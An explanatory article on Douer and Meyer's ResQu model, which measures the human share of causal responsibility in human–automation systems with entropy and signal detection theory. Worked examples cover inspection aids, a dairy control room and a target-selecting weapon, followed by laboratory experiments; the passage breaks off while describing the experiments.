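# Measuring the human share of responsibility in human–automation systems with information theory

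## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

Human–automation interaction is the study of people and machines working together, such as a pilot with an autopilot or a radiologist with a program that marks suspicious scans. One question in the field is how much of the result comes from the person. The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model expresses this share as a number between 0 and 1. Douer and Meyer described the model in a 2018 preprint from Tel Aviv University's department of industrial engineering, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. *IEEE Transactions on Automation Science and Engineering* published the final version in April 2020.

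An extreme case shows what the number is for. An operator sits in a room with one light and one button, under orders to press the button whenever the light comes on. The operator has no other information, and so can't find out why the light came on or whether it should have. Anyone who can see the light already knows what the operator will do, so a wire from the light to the button could replace the operator without changing how the system behaves. Yet the operator is formally in charge, because nothing happens until the button is pressed.

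Douer and Meyer ask whether a person is responsible for harm caused by an action when that person learned of an event only through a system that collects and analyses all the data, and then did what the system indicated. Real jobs are rarely this simple, though some come close.

### Four meanings of responsibility

The answer depends on which kind of responsibility is meant. Role responsibility covers the duties that an organisation has assigned to a person and will hold that person to account for. Causal responsibility is what the person actually contributed. Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns punishment and compensation, and moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. The button-presser has a clear role and might well face a lawsuit, but their causal contribution looks like zero. Whether blame is fair probably depends on what they knew about the button.

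The ResQu model measures only causal responsibility. It covers the action that the person and the machine carry out together, not the harm or benefit that follows. Douer and Meyer point out that psychologists treat causal contribution as a primary condition for blame, and that courts rely on it when they assign liability. A very low score therefore weakens the case for blaming the operator. But it doesn't rule out blame, because people can be blamed for failing to contribute, as when a guard sleeps through a shift.

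Douer and Meyer want to measure the operator's average contribution over all the events a system will meet, because a designer has to choose between systems before knowing which events will come. This is different from whether the operator caused a particular action. The operator did cause each one, because nothing would have happened without the press.

### The responsibility gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, in which he asked who is responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from a condition most people accept, that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. Control requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among real alternatives. With ordinary machines, responsibility is divided according to the operating manual. An operator who runs the device as the manual describes accepts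 the consequences, and the manufacturer is responsible if the device departs from the manual.

Learning machines break this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores an image of each stretch of terrain with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and uses those records to steer. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing. Nobody had enough control over the rover to deserve the blame.

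Matthias thinks humans often cannot check a machine's decisions, either because the machine has more information than its supervisor or because it works too fast. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas. The program is needed only because these areas have no senior pathologist, so no expert is there to verify its diagnoses.

Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war in *Killer Robots*. He considers an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could choose wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would do after learning from experience. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not pick the target. Sparrow holds that the machine itself could be punished only if it could suffer. He concludes that deploying such weapons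 is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

He grants that requiring human approval of each strike would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects combat to become too fast for that, and he doubts that human approval means much when the human depends on a machine for the facts. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer has already sorted the objects on the display into friends and foes. That pilot can use more information than the operator with the light, but perhaps not much more when there are only seconds to decide.

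To close the responsibility gap, Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command. Both proposals concern who should answer for what the weapon does, and a general could accept responsibility without anyone working out how much the general contributed.

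Sparrow says he means moral and legal responsibility, not "mere causal responsibility". Douer and Meyer study the causal responsibility he set aside. They also use "responsibility gap" more narrowly than he or Matthias would, to mean the lack of any way to divide causal responsibility between people and machines. A good measure could close that gap but not Sparrow's, because finding that the operator contributed nothing would still leave nobody to answer for the dead soldiers.

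### Duty without influence

Engineers had noticed a related problem well before the philosophers. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a hypothetical computer consultant of a kind that expert-system designers were then building. The user gives it data, receives a solution, and can accept or override that solution, but is responsible for the outcome. Woods calls the danger a responsibility/authority double-bind. Since users can in practice only accept or reject solutions, some will reject them all, perhaps by finding reasons to think the machine unreliable, while others will accept them all because the consequences of a mistaken override are too serious. He contrasts this with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

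Douer and Meyer broaden the diagnosis beyond Woods's double bind, in which a person lacks the authority that the job requires. A person may also have the authority but be unable to use it because the system is opaque. Even in a well-designed system, someone free to override every decision may hardly affect what the system does over the long run because of the probabilities involved. For instance, the machine may be so accurate that a sensible person seldom finds reason to disagree with it.

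Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that after an accident the human takes the damage and the technology comes out intact. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred the level from another tank, concluded that too much water was flowing, and shut off the pumps that were cooling the core. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny the errors, but she also points to the design of the control room and to managers who had let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks.

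The operators at Three Mile Island were in a different position from the button-presser. They had a great deal of influence and overrode an automatic safety system, but they lacked correct information. A measure of causal contribution would not clear them, and it isn't meant to measure how well anyone understood the situation.

### Uncertainty in bits

To put a number on contribution, Douer and Meyer borrow from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Its central quantity is entropy, a measure of how uncertain we are about something before we look. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so that rare outcomes surprise us more, and entropy is the average surprise:

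H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries 0.152 bits of surprise and tails carries 3.322, so the coin's entropy is the weighted average, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.469 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once we know Y. Go back to the room with the light and give the operator a window, so that the operator sometimes sees a reason to disagree with the light. Over 100 cases the record might look like this:

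| | Button pressed | Button not pressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Light off | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The operator presses in half of the cases, so for someone who can't see the light, the press is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, and H(press) is 1 bit. Seeing the light reduces the uncertainty to that of the 90/10 coin, whether the light is on or off, so H(press|light) is 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the mutual information between the light and the press, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

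Subtracting the entropy of the light (1 bit) from the entropy of the four cells together (1.469 bits) gives the same result, and this method is often easier to use with real data.

Without the window, the operator presses in all 50 cases when the light is on and in none of the others. H(press) is still 1 bit, but H(press|light) falls to 0, meaning that anyone who can see the light knows what the operator will do. The responsibility score is the conditional entropy, H(press|light), divided by the entropy, H(press).

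Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show on its own that the light influenced the operator and not the reverse. Establishing that requires knowing how the system works. Douer and Meyer also assume that the system is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record of one system reveals those probabilities.

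### Signals and noise

Entropy describes how the operator's choices vary with the machine's output. Douer and Meyer predict those choices from the abilities of the operator and the machine, using signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions from ambiguous evidence. By convention, the signal is the rare thing to find, such as a malfunction, a cyberattack or a tumour, and everything else is noise (Douer and Meyer, 2019, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*).

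Suppose each case gives the observer a single reading on a scale. Readings from noise follow a bell curve, and readings from signals follow another bell curve of the same width, shifted to the right. The curves overlap, so a reading in the middle could come from either. The detection sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the observer can only guess.

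The observer also needs a cutoff above which to respond "signal". Each response is then a true positive (a signal detected), a false negative (a signal missed), a false positive (noise mistaken for a signal) or a true negative (noise correctly identified as noise). The theory describes the cutoff by the response criterion, β, which is the height of the signal curve at the cutoff divided by the height of the noise curve there. If zero is halfway between the two peaks, the cutoff is at ln β / d′.

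Where should it lie? That depends on how common signals are and on what each outcome is worth. Write P for the probability of a signal and V for the value of an outcome, with costs counted as negative. Treating a case as a signal gains V_TP − V_FN if it really is one, and loses V_TN − V_FP if it is noise. The observer should respond "signal" whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, and a little algebra with Bayes' rule turns this into the optimal criterion:

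β* = ((1 − P)/P) × (V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN)

Suppose that one case in five is a signal, and that every correct response is worth 1 and every error −1. Then β* = 4 × 2/2 = 4, and the observer should demand strong evidence before responding "signal". If a missed signal costs 7 instead of 1, β* drops to 4 × 2/8 = 1 and the cutoff moves to the midpoint. Here is what each criterion yields for a weaker and a stronger observer:

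| d′ | β | Signals caught | Noise that triggers a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19% | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 4 | 62% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The observer in the first row misses four signals in five, but this may be the best strategy when the evidence is weak, signals are rare and both kinds of error are equally bad. A person and a machine can therefore disagree either because one is better at distinguishing signals from noise or because they weigh misses and false alarms differently.

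### Work in stages, and the channels between them

Answering the question also requires a description of who does what. Douer and Meyer use one from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who in 2000 divided the work of a human–automation system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. A typical hazard alarm handles the analysis and leaves the choice of action to a person. A car's emergency braking system can override the driver at the last stage. In the room with the light, the machine handles the first three stages and the operator only carries out the action.

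To measure how much each party contributed, which a chart of stages can't do, Douer and Meyer use Roger Conant's 1976 treatment of a system as a network of information channels. Each variable transmits information about its own value to other variables, and entropy and mutual information measure how much gets through. In the windowless room, information follows a single chain from the world to the light, then to the operator, then to the action. The window adds a channel directly from the world to the operator. Douer and Meyer assume that no information gets lost or garbled inside the combined system. Under that assumption, any variation in the action that the machine's variables don't explain must have come in through the human.

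## Calculating the share a well-informed operator would have

The operator with the window has a responsibility score of 0.469, calculated from a record of 100 cases. A designer choosing between unbuilt systems has no such record, but can calculate theoretical responsibility in advance. This is the score that a rational operator who knows how good the machine is would have. Both scores use the same formula and differ only in where the probabilities come from.

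### From a diagram to a number

Douer and Meyer start with a diagram of who gets which information. It gives the machine and the human parallel sets of variables that follow the four stages of work. The world is in one of several states, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and each state has measurable features. The machine measures those features (Y₁ to Yₘ), uses the readings to calculate how probable each state is (Yₐ), and selects an action (Yₛ). The human's corresponding variables are X₁ to Xₘ, Xₐ and Xₛ. Arrows between the two sides show what information each gets about the other's work. Most real systems need only part of this diagram. A simple alarm, for example, passes on only one result.

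The second step is to choose the output, Z, which is the action finally carried out. This may differ from the action the human chose, as when a car's emergency braking overrides the driver.

Then the analyst lists every automation variable that could affect Z. Leaving one out can raise the human score but never lower it, because knowing another variable never increases uncertainty about Z on average. For example, if a control room has an alarm and a screen showing a computer's forecast, but the analyst records only the alarm, then any action the operator takes because of the forecast will look like the operator's own contribution.

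The fourth step is usually the hardest, because it requires the joint distribution: how often each combination of automation values and output occurs. The analyst can estimate it from a long record or derive it from the known properties of the people and machines. Once it is available, the score follows directly:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

This is the same ratio as for the light and the button, except that the numerator now accounts for everything the machine measured, calculated and recommended.

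The formula becomes much simpler for a binary decision aid, an automated component that sorts each case into one of two classes and leaves the choice to a person. Call the aid's classification Y and the person's choice X. Since the person has the final word, Z is the same as X, and the aid affects the choice only through Y. The score is then

Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the four combinations of classification and choice.

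Anyone who takes the formula from the later papers should check the numerator, which is misprinted in some of them. In the 2019 preprint of their laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer print it as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the aid once the operator's choice is known. The same error appears in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) and *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022). It can produce a share above the maximum of 1. For example, if an operator acts in 10% of cases and ignores an alarm that sounds in half of them, the joint entropy is 1.469 bits, the alarm's entropy is 1 bit and the operator's is 0.469. The correct formula gives (1.469 − 1)/0.469 = 1, as it should for someone who ignores the alarm. The misprinted one gives 1/0.469, or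 about 2.13.

### Reading the score

A score of 0 means that the automation variables completely determine the output, as the light did in the windowless room. A score of 1 means that the output is statistically independent of the automation, as it would be if the operator covered the light with tape. A score in between is a share of uncertainty, not a share of decisions. The operator with the window departed from the light in only 10 of 100 cases, but those departures leave enough uncertainty for a score of 0.469.

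Statisticians will recognise most of this. Theil's uncertainty coefficient, U, is the proportion of the uncertainty about one variable that disappears once another is known:

U(X|Y) = (H(X) − H(X|Y)) / H(X)

For a binary aid, Resp(Z) = 1 − U(X|Y). Douer and Meyer say their approach differs from Theil's because it measures the remaining uncertainty and covers a whole system of interdependent variables. The first difference only means subtracting U from 1. The second matters more because the analyst must decide which variables belong to the machine before calculating anything.

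The score is undefined for an operator who always does the same thing. If a clerk approves every application, then H(X) = 0 and H(X|Y) = 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. The clerk's approvals are independent of the aid, which would justify a score of 1, but anyone who knows the aid's classification can also predict them perfectly, which would justify a score of 0. A clerk who refuses one application in a thousand has a defined score, but it rests on a handful of refusals and could change a great deal with the next one.

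### A factory inspector with a weak aid

An example from Douer and Meyer's experiments shows how a theoretical score is calculated. In their imaginary quality-control job, an inspector sees each item as a rectangle on a screen and must accept or reject it. Forty percent of the items are defective. Defective items tend to be longer than intact ones, but the two length distributions overlap. The inspector earns 1 point for every correct decision, loses 1 for rejecting an intact item, and loses 2 for accepting a defective one, because it is especially important not to deliver defective goods.

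These numbers fix the best criterion for an inspector working alone:

β* = (0.6/0.4) × (1 − (−1))/(1 − (−2)) = 1.5 × 2/3 = 1

The rarity of defects favors rejecting fewer items, while the higher cost of missing one favors rejecting more. Here the two effects cancel, so the cutoff lies midway between the two peaks, at 0 on a scale where intact items average −0.5 and defective items average +0.5. The distance between these averages gives the inspector a detection sensitivity, d′, of 1.

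The operator now gets an equally good aid, with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 1. The aid classifies each item from its own evidence, then shows a red light for "defective" or a green light for "intact". The light is red for 69% of defective items and 31% of intact ones, so it is red for 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.6 × 0.31, or about 46% of all items. By Bayes' rule, an item has a 60% chance of being defective if the light is red and a 23% chance if it is green.

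A rational inspector puts these updated probabilities in place of the original 40% and so ends up with two criteria:

- after red, β = (0.40/0.60) × 2/3 ≈ 0.45
- after green, β = (0.77/0.23) × 2/3 ≈ 2.24

The cutoff is ln β / d′, so it moves to about −0.8 after a red light and +0.8 after a green one. The inspector therefore rejects even fairly short rectangles after a red light, but only long ones after a green light. With the lower cutoff, the inspector rejects 90% of the defective items and 62% of the intact ones. With the higher cutoff, these rates fall to 38% and 10%.

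The inspector's overall chance of rejecting an item with a red light is therefore 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.62, or about 0.79. With a green light it is 0.23 × 0.38 + 0.77 × 0.10, or about 0.16. Over 10,000 items the expected record looks like this:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 3,650 | 967 | 4,617 |
| Green light | 865 | 4,518 | 5,383 |
| Total | 4,515 | 5,485 | 10,000 |

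The entropy is 0.996 bits for the light, 0.993 bits for the inspector's choice, and 1.680 bits for the four cells together. The score is (1.680 − 0.996)/0.993, or 69%. The misprinted formula also gives 69%, which may be why nobody caught the error. The results match because the inspector rejects items about as often as the light turns red, so the entropies of the light and the choice are almost equal.

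The inspector and the aid are equally good detectors, but they don't share responsibility equally because their roles differ. The inspector sees a continuous length but receives only one of two colours from the aid, so any finer detail in the aid's evidence is lost. The score also credits the aid only to the extent that the colour determines the final choice, and assigns the rest to the human.

### The same inspector with a better aid

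If the aid's sensitivity rises to 2.3 and nothing else changes, the red light comes on for 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones. An item with a red light then has an 82% chance of being defective, and one with a green light has a 9% chance. The inspector's cutoffs move outward to about −1.9 and +1.9.

A cutoff of −1.9 is well below the average reading for an intact item, so the inspector should reject nearly everything with a red light, including all but about 7% of the intact items that the aid has misclassified. Overall, a rational inspector rejects 98% of items after a red light and 1% after a green one. Over 10,000 items, the inspector departs from the aid about 156 times, compared with 1,832 times when the aid was weak. The uncertainty left once the colour is known falls to 0.116 bits, and the score drops from 69% to 12%.

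The inspector is the same in both factories, with the same eyesight, the same authority to overrule the aid and the same two buttons. The job description would also be the same, but the inspector's causal contribution in one factory is less than a fifth of that in the other.

Douer and Meyer also calculated what happens when the inspector is better. The gap in the table is the distance between the inspector's two cutoffs.

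| | Aid with d′ = 1 | Aid with d′ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector with d′ = 1 | 69% (gap 1.6) | 12% (gap 3.9) |
| Inspector with d′ = 2.3 | 87% (gap 0.7) | 47% (gap 1.7) |

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the rule behind the gaps. After an alarm, the operator should multiply their criterion, β, by the aid's false-alarm rate divided by its hit rate. After silence, they should multiply it by the aid's rate of correct silence divided by its miss rate. The base rate and the payoffs cancel in the ratio of the two resulting criteria, so that ratio depends only on the quality of the aid. Dividing ln β by d′, the operator's own ability, converts each criterion into a cutoff on the scale. Both inspectors in the right-hand column make the same change to their criteria, but the sharper inspector moves the cutoff less because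 each step along the scale is stronger evidence.

Their paper also shows how little a weaker partner can add. They treat the human and the aid as one combined detector and calculate the highest sensitivity it could reach. When each has a d′ of 1, the maximum is about 1.3. When the aid has a d′ of 2 and the human still has 1, it is about 2.06, barely more than the aid would achieve alone. An operator who insisted on a larger share in such a system would make the decisions worse, so a low theoretical score isn't a sign of laziness.

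### A control room where the score is zero

Theoretical responsibility scores can reach zero in ordinary workplaces. Douer and colleagues applied the model to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers, each fitted with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. Occasionally a sensor short-circuits and sends the alert while the container still holds milk, which flushing ruins. The operator can climb a ladder to check, but this takes 15 minutes and delays production.

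Each container empties about 4.8 times a day, while a sensor fault occurs about once a month across all 30 containers, so only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators also have their own information, because they connect the pipes for each refill and can often remember which containers they filled recently. They estimated that their own judgement would be right 90% of the time.

Suppose an alert arrives while the operator believes that the container still has milk in it. The chance that it is empty is still 99.8%, because a memory that is wrong one time in ten is much weaker evidence than an alert that is wrong one time in 4,000. Checking an empty container costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full one costs 5,040. The expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing. Checking would be cheaper only if the chance of finding milk were above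 roughly 13%.

So the operator should always press the button after an alert, whatever they remember. The alert then completely determines the action, so H(X|Y) and the score are both 0. Unlike the operator in the windowless room, this one has independent information, but it is never strong enough to change the decision.

The result depends on both the sensor and the costs. If a ruined batch cost a thousand times more, the best policy would be to look whenever memory contradicted the alert, and the score would no longer be zero. A manager can therefore alter the operator's causal share by changing the costs, without changing the equipment or retraining anyone.

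### What has to hold for the number to mean anything

The formula requires the system to be stationary and ergodic, but people learn and get tired, and pooling data across such changes can distort the score. Suppose an operator works with an alarm that sounds half the time. For the first 50 cases, the operator ignores it and acts in a random half of them, for a score of 1. For the next 50, the operator follows it every time, for a score of 0. If an analyst pools all 100 cases, the operator's choice matches the alarm in about 75 of them and the score is 0.81, which matches neither period nor their average of 0.5. Pooling data from two operators who behave differently would cause the same problem.

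Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, advise analysts to limit the calculation to periods of stable behaviour. In their own laboratory work, they used only data collected after participants had finished learning the task. For a system that is still changing, they suggested in the original paper calculating the score repeatedly to see whether it settles. If there is no stable period, they recommend treating the result with caution and checking how much it changes when the inputs change.

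Resp(Z) can be calculated for any operator, sensible or foolish, because it depends only on probabilities. The theoretical scores of 69% and 12%, however, assume that the inspector knows the aid's sensitivity and criterion, combines the evidence by Bayes' rule and tries to earn as many points as possible. Such an inspector fully knows how the aid performs in general, including that 13% of intact items get a red light, but can't tell which items those are. Real operators often misjudge an aid's accuracy, so their scores can be far from the theoretical ones.

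The calculation also assumes that, among items of the same kind, defective or intact, the inspector's errors are unrelated to the aid's. This is reasonable if one relies on length and the other on, say, weight, but much less so if both rely on the same photograph, because an item that misleads one will tend to mislead the other. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap, along with people's tendency to treat a recommendation as independent confirmation when it rests on evidence they have already seen.

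Such assumptions would make a precise figure like 12% hard to defend for a real workplace. Douer and Meyer suggest that an analyst may not need one, since estimating how much better the aid is than the human can be enough to narrow the range of possible scores. Their main evidence comes from a model of a weapon.

### A weapon that selects targets

The weapon system scans an area, detects every object in it and classifies each one as a target or as noise, which is anything that resembles a target but that nobody should attack. A human operator receives this classification and also has independent evidence, such as a camera image when the system relies on electromagnetic signals. The operator decides whether to engage or abort, and the system does the rest, including aiming and firing. The operator can reject a target the system proposes or order an attack on an object it classified as noise.

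One object in five is a target, so noise is four times as common as targets. Douer and Meyer set the ratio of payoffs at 2/3, meaning that a correct decision about a real target matters one and a half times as much as a correct decision about noise. The best criterion is therefore 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. The payoff ratio is a surprising choice for a weapon, since the noise might include civilians. But Douer and Meyer report that other values lead to the same conclusions as long as the human and the machine share them and agree on how common targets are.

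They then varied both sensitivities from 0.6, where a detector is only a little better than guessing, to 3, where it seldom makes a mistake. The score depends heavily on the ratio R, which is the machine's d′ divided by the human's:

| How the machine compares with the human | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third as sensitive | Almost all |
| Equally sensitive, both poor | 60–80% |
| Equally sensitive, both good | 40–60% |
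| More than twice as sensitive | Below 20% |
| More than three times as sensitive | Very close to 0 |

The operator makes the final decision in every row. Even so, an operator who uses the machine as well as possible contributes less than a fifth of the result once the machine is twice as sensitive as they are.

Douer and Meyer explain the two middle rows this way: a poor machine adds little to what the operator knows, so the operator relies more on personal judgement. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the factory the gap between the inspector's cutoffs barely changes (from 1.6 to 1.7) when the d′ of both detectors rises from 1 to 2.3, yet the score falls from 69% to 47%. Part of the fall must occur because two good detectors are usually both right, and so agree more often whether or not one influences the other.

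### Two general results

Douer and Meyer state the pattern as two propositions. Proposition 1 is that the human share falls steadily as the machine's sensitivity increases and rises steadily as the human's sensitivity increases.

They argue for each half separately. If the human improves while the machine stays the same, the two criteria don't change, because they depend only on the machine, the base rate and the payoffs. But the cutoffs are the logarithms of those criteria divided by the human's d′, so as d′ grows, both cutoffs move towards zero and therefore towards each other. The machine's classification then has less effect on how the human responds to a given piece of evidence.

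If the machine improves instead, an object it classifies as a target becomes increasingly certain to be one, so the human's cutoff drops until they engage almost every such object. For objects it classifies as noise, the cutoff rises until they engage almost none. H(X|Y) therefore approaches 0, while H(X) approaches the entropy of whether an object is a target, which is 0.722 bits when one object in five is a target. The score is the ratio of H(X|Y) to H(X), so it also approaches 0.

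If the human and the machine attach the same values to outcomes, the human share approaches 0 as R grows without limit and 1 as R falls to zero (Proposition 2).

The argument uses the combined sensitivity of the two detectors, the human and the machine. If the human is rational, this can't be lower than the sensitivity of the better detector. It also can't exceed √(d′²_Human + d′²_Automation), which they would reach by combining all their evidence without loss. When the machine is vastly better, that upper limit is hardly above the machine's own sensitivity, so the human has almost nothing to add and the rational course is to follow the machine. Douer and Meyer reverse the argument for a human who is vastly better, but the reversed argument holds only if the machine is close to guessing, because an excellent human and a decent machine will still agree whenever both are right.

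Proposition 2 also implies, less obviously, that the human can have a high share without being good at the task. Someone who can barely tell targets from noise will still account for nearly all of the result if the machine is much worse. The score compares the two parties with each other, so a high value doesn't indicate whether the decisions are good.

### When the human and the machine want different things

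Neither proposition accounts for disagreement about values. The engineers who set the machine's criterion may care more about missed targets than the operator does, or expect targets to be more common. Douer and Meyer examined what happens when the machine's criterion differs from the operator's.

The difference between the human's and the machine's criteria hardly matters if the human is three times as sensitive as the machine, because the human's share is very high anyway. But if the machine is three times as sensitive as the human, the human's share is below 10% when the criteria are similar and rises to between 40% and 50% when one is more than ten times the other. The effect is stronger still when the machine is only one and a half times as sensitive as the human and neither detector is very good.

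Douer and Meyer's explanation is that the machine's recommendations no longer serve the operator's aims, so the operator relies on them less. In the factory example, a designer who especially wanted to avoid missing defects might lower the criterion of the accurate aid, which has a d′ of 2.3, from 1 to 0.1. The red light would then come on for 98% of defective items but also for 44% of intact ones. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 0.45, the same as for the weak aid. A red light from the accurate aid is therefore no better as evidence than one from the weak aid, and the inspector has to examine those items as carefully as before.

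The aid shows green, by contrast, for only 2% of defective items, so the inspector can accept almost everything with a green light. Red and green lights together give a score of 49%, compared with 12% when the aid and the inspector had the same criterion. Raising the aid's criterion to 10 reverses the pattern, so that red lights are nearly conclusive and green lights need checking, and gives a score of 52%.

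The inspector's larger share in these examples reflects real work, since someone has to sort the false alarms from the defects. But the extra work comes from a mismatch that the designer could remove by changing one setting. An organisation could therefore raise its operators' scores by choosing a bad threshold, which would not be an improvement.

### In the loop and on the loop

The weapon can involve its operator in two ways. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes a target, and the attack goes ahead only if the operator authorises it. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it. Governments and campaigners often treat having a human in the loop as a much stronger safeguard.

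In Douer and Meyer's model, the two arrangements have the same score. In both, the operator receives the machine's classification, combines it with other evidence and decides whether to engage or abort. The arrangements differ in which decision requires a physical action. An operator who wants to engage presses a button in the first arrangement and does nothing in the second. If the operator always carries out their decision, the joint distribution of classifications and attacks is the same in both arrangements, and so is every entropy calculated from it.

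This equivalence holds only if the operator decides in time, and Douer and Meyer say that it does not account for time. In the factory example with the weak aid, the inspector might fail to respond to one item in five, at random. If the machine needs approval to reject an item, it accepts all the items the inspector doesn't get to, and the score rises from 69% to 78%. If the machine rejects items with a red light unless the inspector objects, it sorts those items by the light alone, and the score falls to 60%.

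The fall to 60% makes sense, because the machine now decides some cases alone. The rise to 78% is harder to accept, because the inspector gets a greater share for failing to respond. The formula counts everything that the automation variables don't explain as the human's share, including lapses of attention as well as judgement.

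## Measuring what operators actually contribute

The scores of 69% and 12% describe a rational, well-informed inspector. Measured responsibility uses the same formula but takes its probabilities from what people actually did. Douer and Meyer measured it in three laboratory experiments with students. In all three, students who were poor at the task and had an accurate aid kept about four times the share of responsibility that a rational person would have.

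### From a log to a score

For each case, an analyst needs to log what the aid indicated when the operator decided and what the operator finally did. The analyst can compute the score without knowing the truth about the case, which helps in workplaces where nobody learns whether a rejected item was defective. The analyst should start a new log after any change to the aid, such as a new threshold, because the formula assumes stable probabilities.

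The analyst then discards the decisions the operator made while still learning. Douer and Meyer had each participant make 100 decisions with each aid, told them that the first 50 were mainly for practice, and scored only the last 50.

The remaining cases go into a two-by-two table. In the third experiment, from 2022, 30 students worked with an aid that had a d′ of 2.3 while a second student watched. Douer and Meyer report that after a red light the students rejected 85% of the defective items and 62% of the intact ones. After a green light they rejected 30% and 10%. A block of 50 cases close to these averages looks like this:

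| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Green light | 3 | 26 | 29 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The four cells together have an entropy of 1.555 bits, the light has 0.981 bits and the choice has 0.971 bits. The score is (1.555 − 0.981)/0.971, or 59%.

The students' own scores averaged only 49%. The difference probably comes from pooling students who used the light in different ways. The difference was smaller with the weak aid, where the average rates give 87% and the students' own scores averaged 81%, so the students probably varied more in how they used the strong aid. An organisation should therefore calculate a score for each operator before averaging, even though each score is then based on fewer cases.

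### How much 50 cases can reveal

Small samples make choices look more predictable than they are. Two tosses of a fair coin have a 50% chance of landing the same way. The entropy calculated from the observed proportions is 0 if they do and 1 bit if they don't. The estimate therefore averages half a bit, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of this error. With N cases and natural logarithms, a category of probability p contributes about (1 − p)/2N to the shortfall, for a total of about (K − 1)/2N over K categories. In bits, the total is about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2), as given in *Complexity in animal communication* (2013). With 50 cases, the entropies of the light and of the choice are each about 0.014 bits too low, and the joint entropy is about 0.043 bits too low.

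The standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds back the expected shortfall. It counts only non-empty cells, according to *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008). In the example, the correction raises the score from 59% to 61%. For an operator who always followed the light, two of the four cells are empty, so the joint entropy and the entropy of the light rise by the same amount and the score stays at 0. Some analysts instead add a small imaginary count to every cell, but the wrong count can make the estimate worse than no correction.

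Chance affects the score far more than this bias does. The student in the table departed from the light seven times. If the student had followed it in two of those cases, one for each colour, the score would have been 47% instead of 59%. By the usual approximation, the standard error of this score is about 13 percentage points, and reducing it to 4 would take 500 cases. A record with no departures can also be misleading, because someone who departs from the aid in 2% of cases has a 36% chance of showing none in a block of 50.

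This limits how well an analyst can check stability by recalculating the score over time. Scores from two successive blocks of 50 will often differ by 15 or 20 points even when the operator hasn't changed. Longer blocks help, but they also give the operator more time to change. Averaging the scores of 30 people reduces this kind of error to between 2 and 3 points, not counting real differences between them.

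### Two experiments with a simulated inspection job

The first experiment used the imaginary factory with the 69% and 12% scores. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University, 48 of them from the engineering faculty, judged whether each rectangle was long (defective) or short (intact). The rectangle appeared in a different place each time, which made it harder to mark a cutoff with a finger on the screen. After each decision, students saw whether they were correct and how many points they had won or lost. Each student received 40 shekels (about $12) and could win another 100 in a lottery that favoured high scorers.

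Douer and Meyer varied the overlap between long and short items so that half of the students had a d′ of 1 and half had a d′ of 2.3. Every student used both a weak aid (d′ = 1) and a strong one (d′ = 2.3), and half of them started with the weak one. The instructions described the job as comparing two systems the factory might buy.

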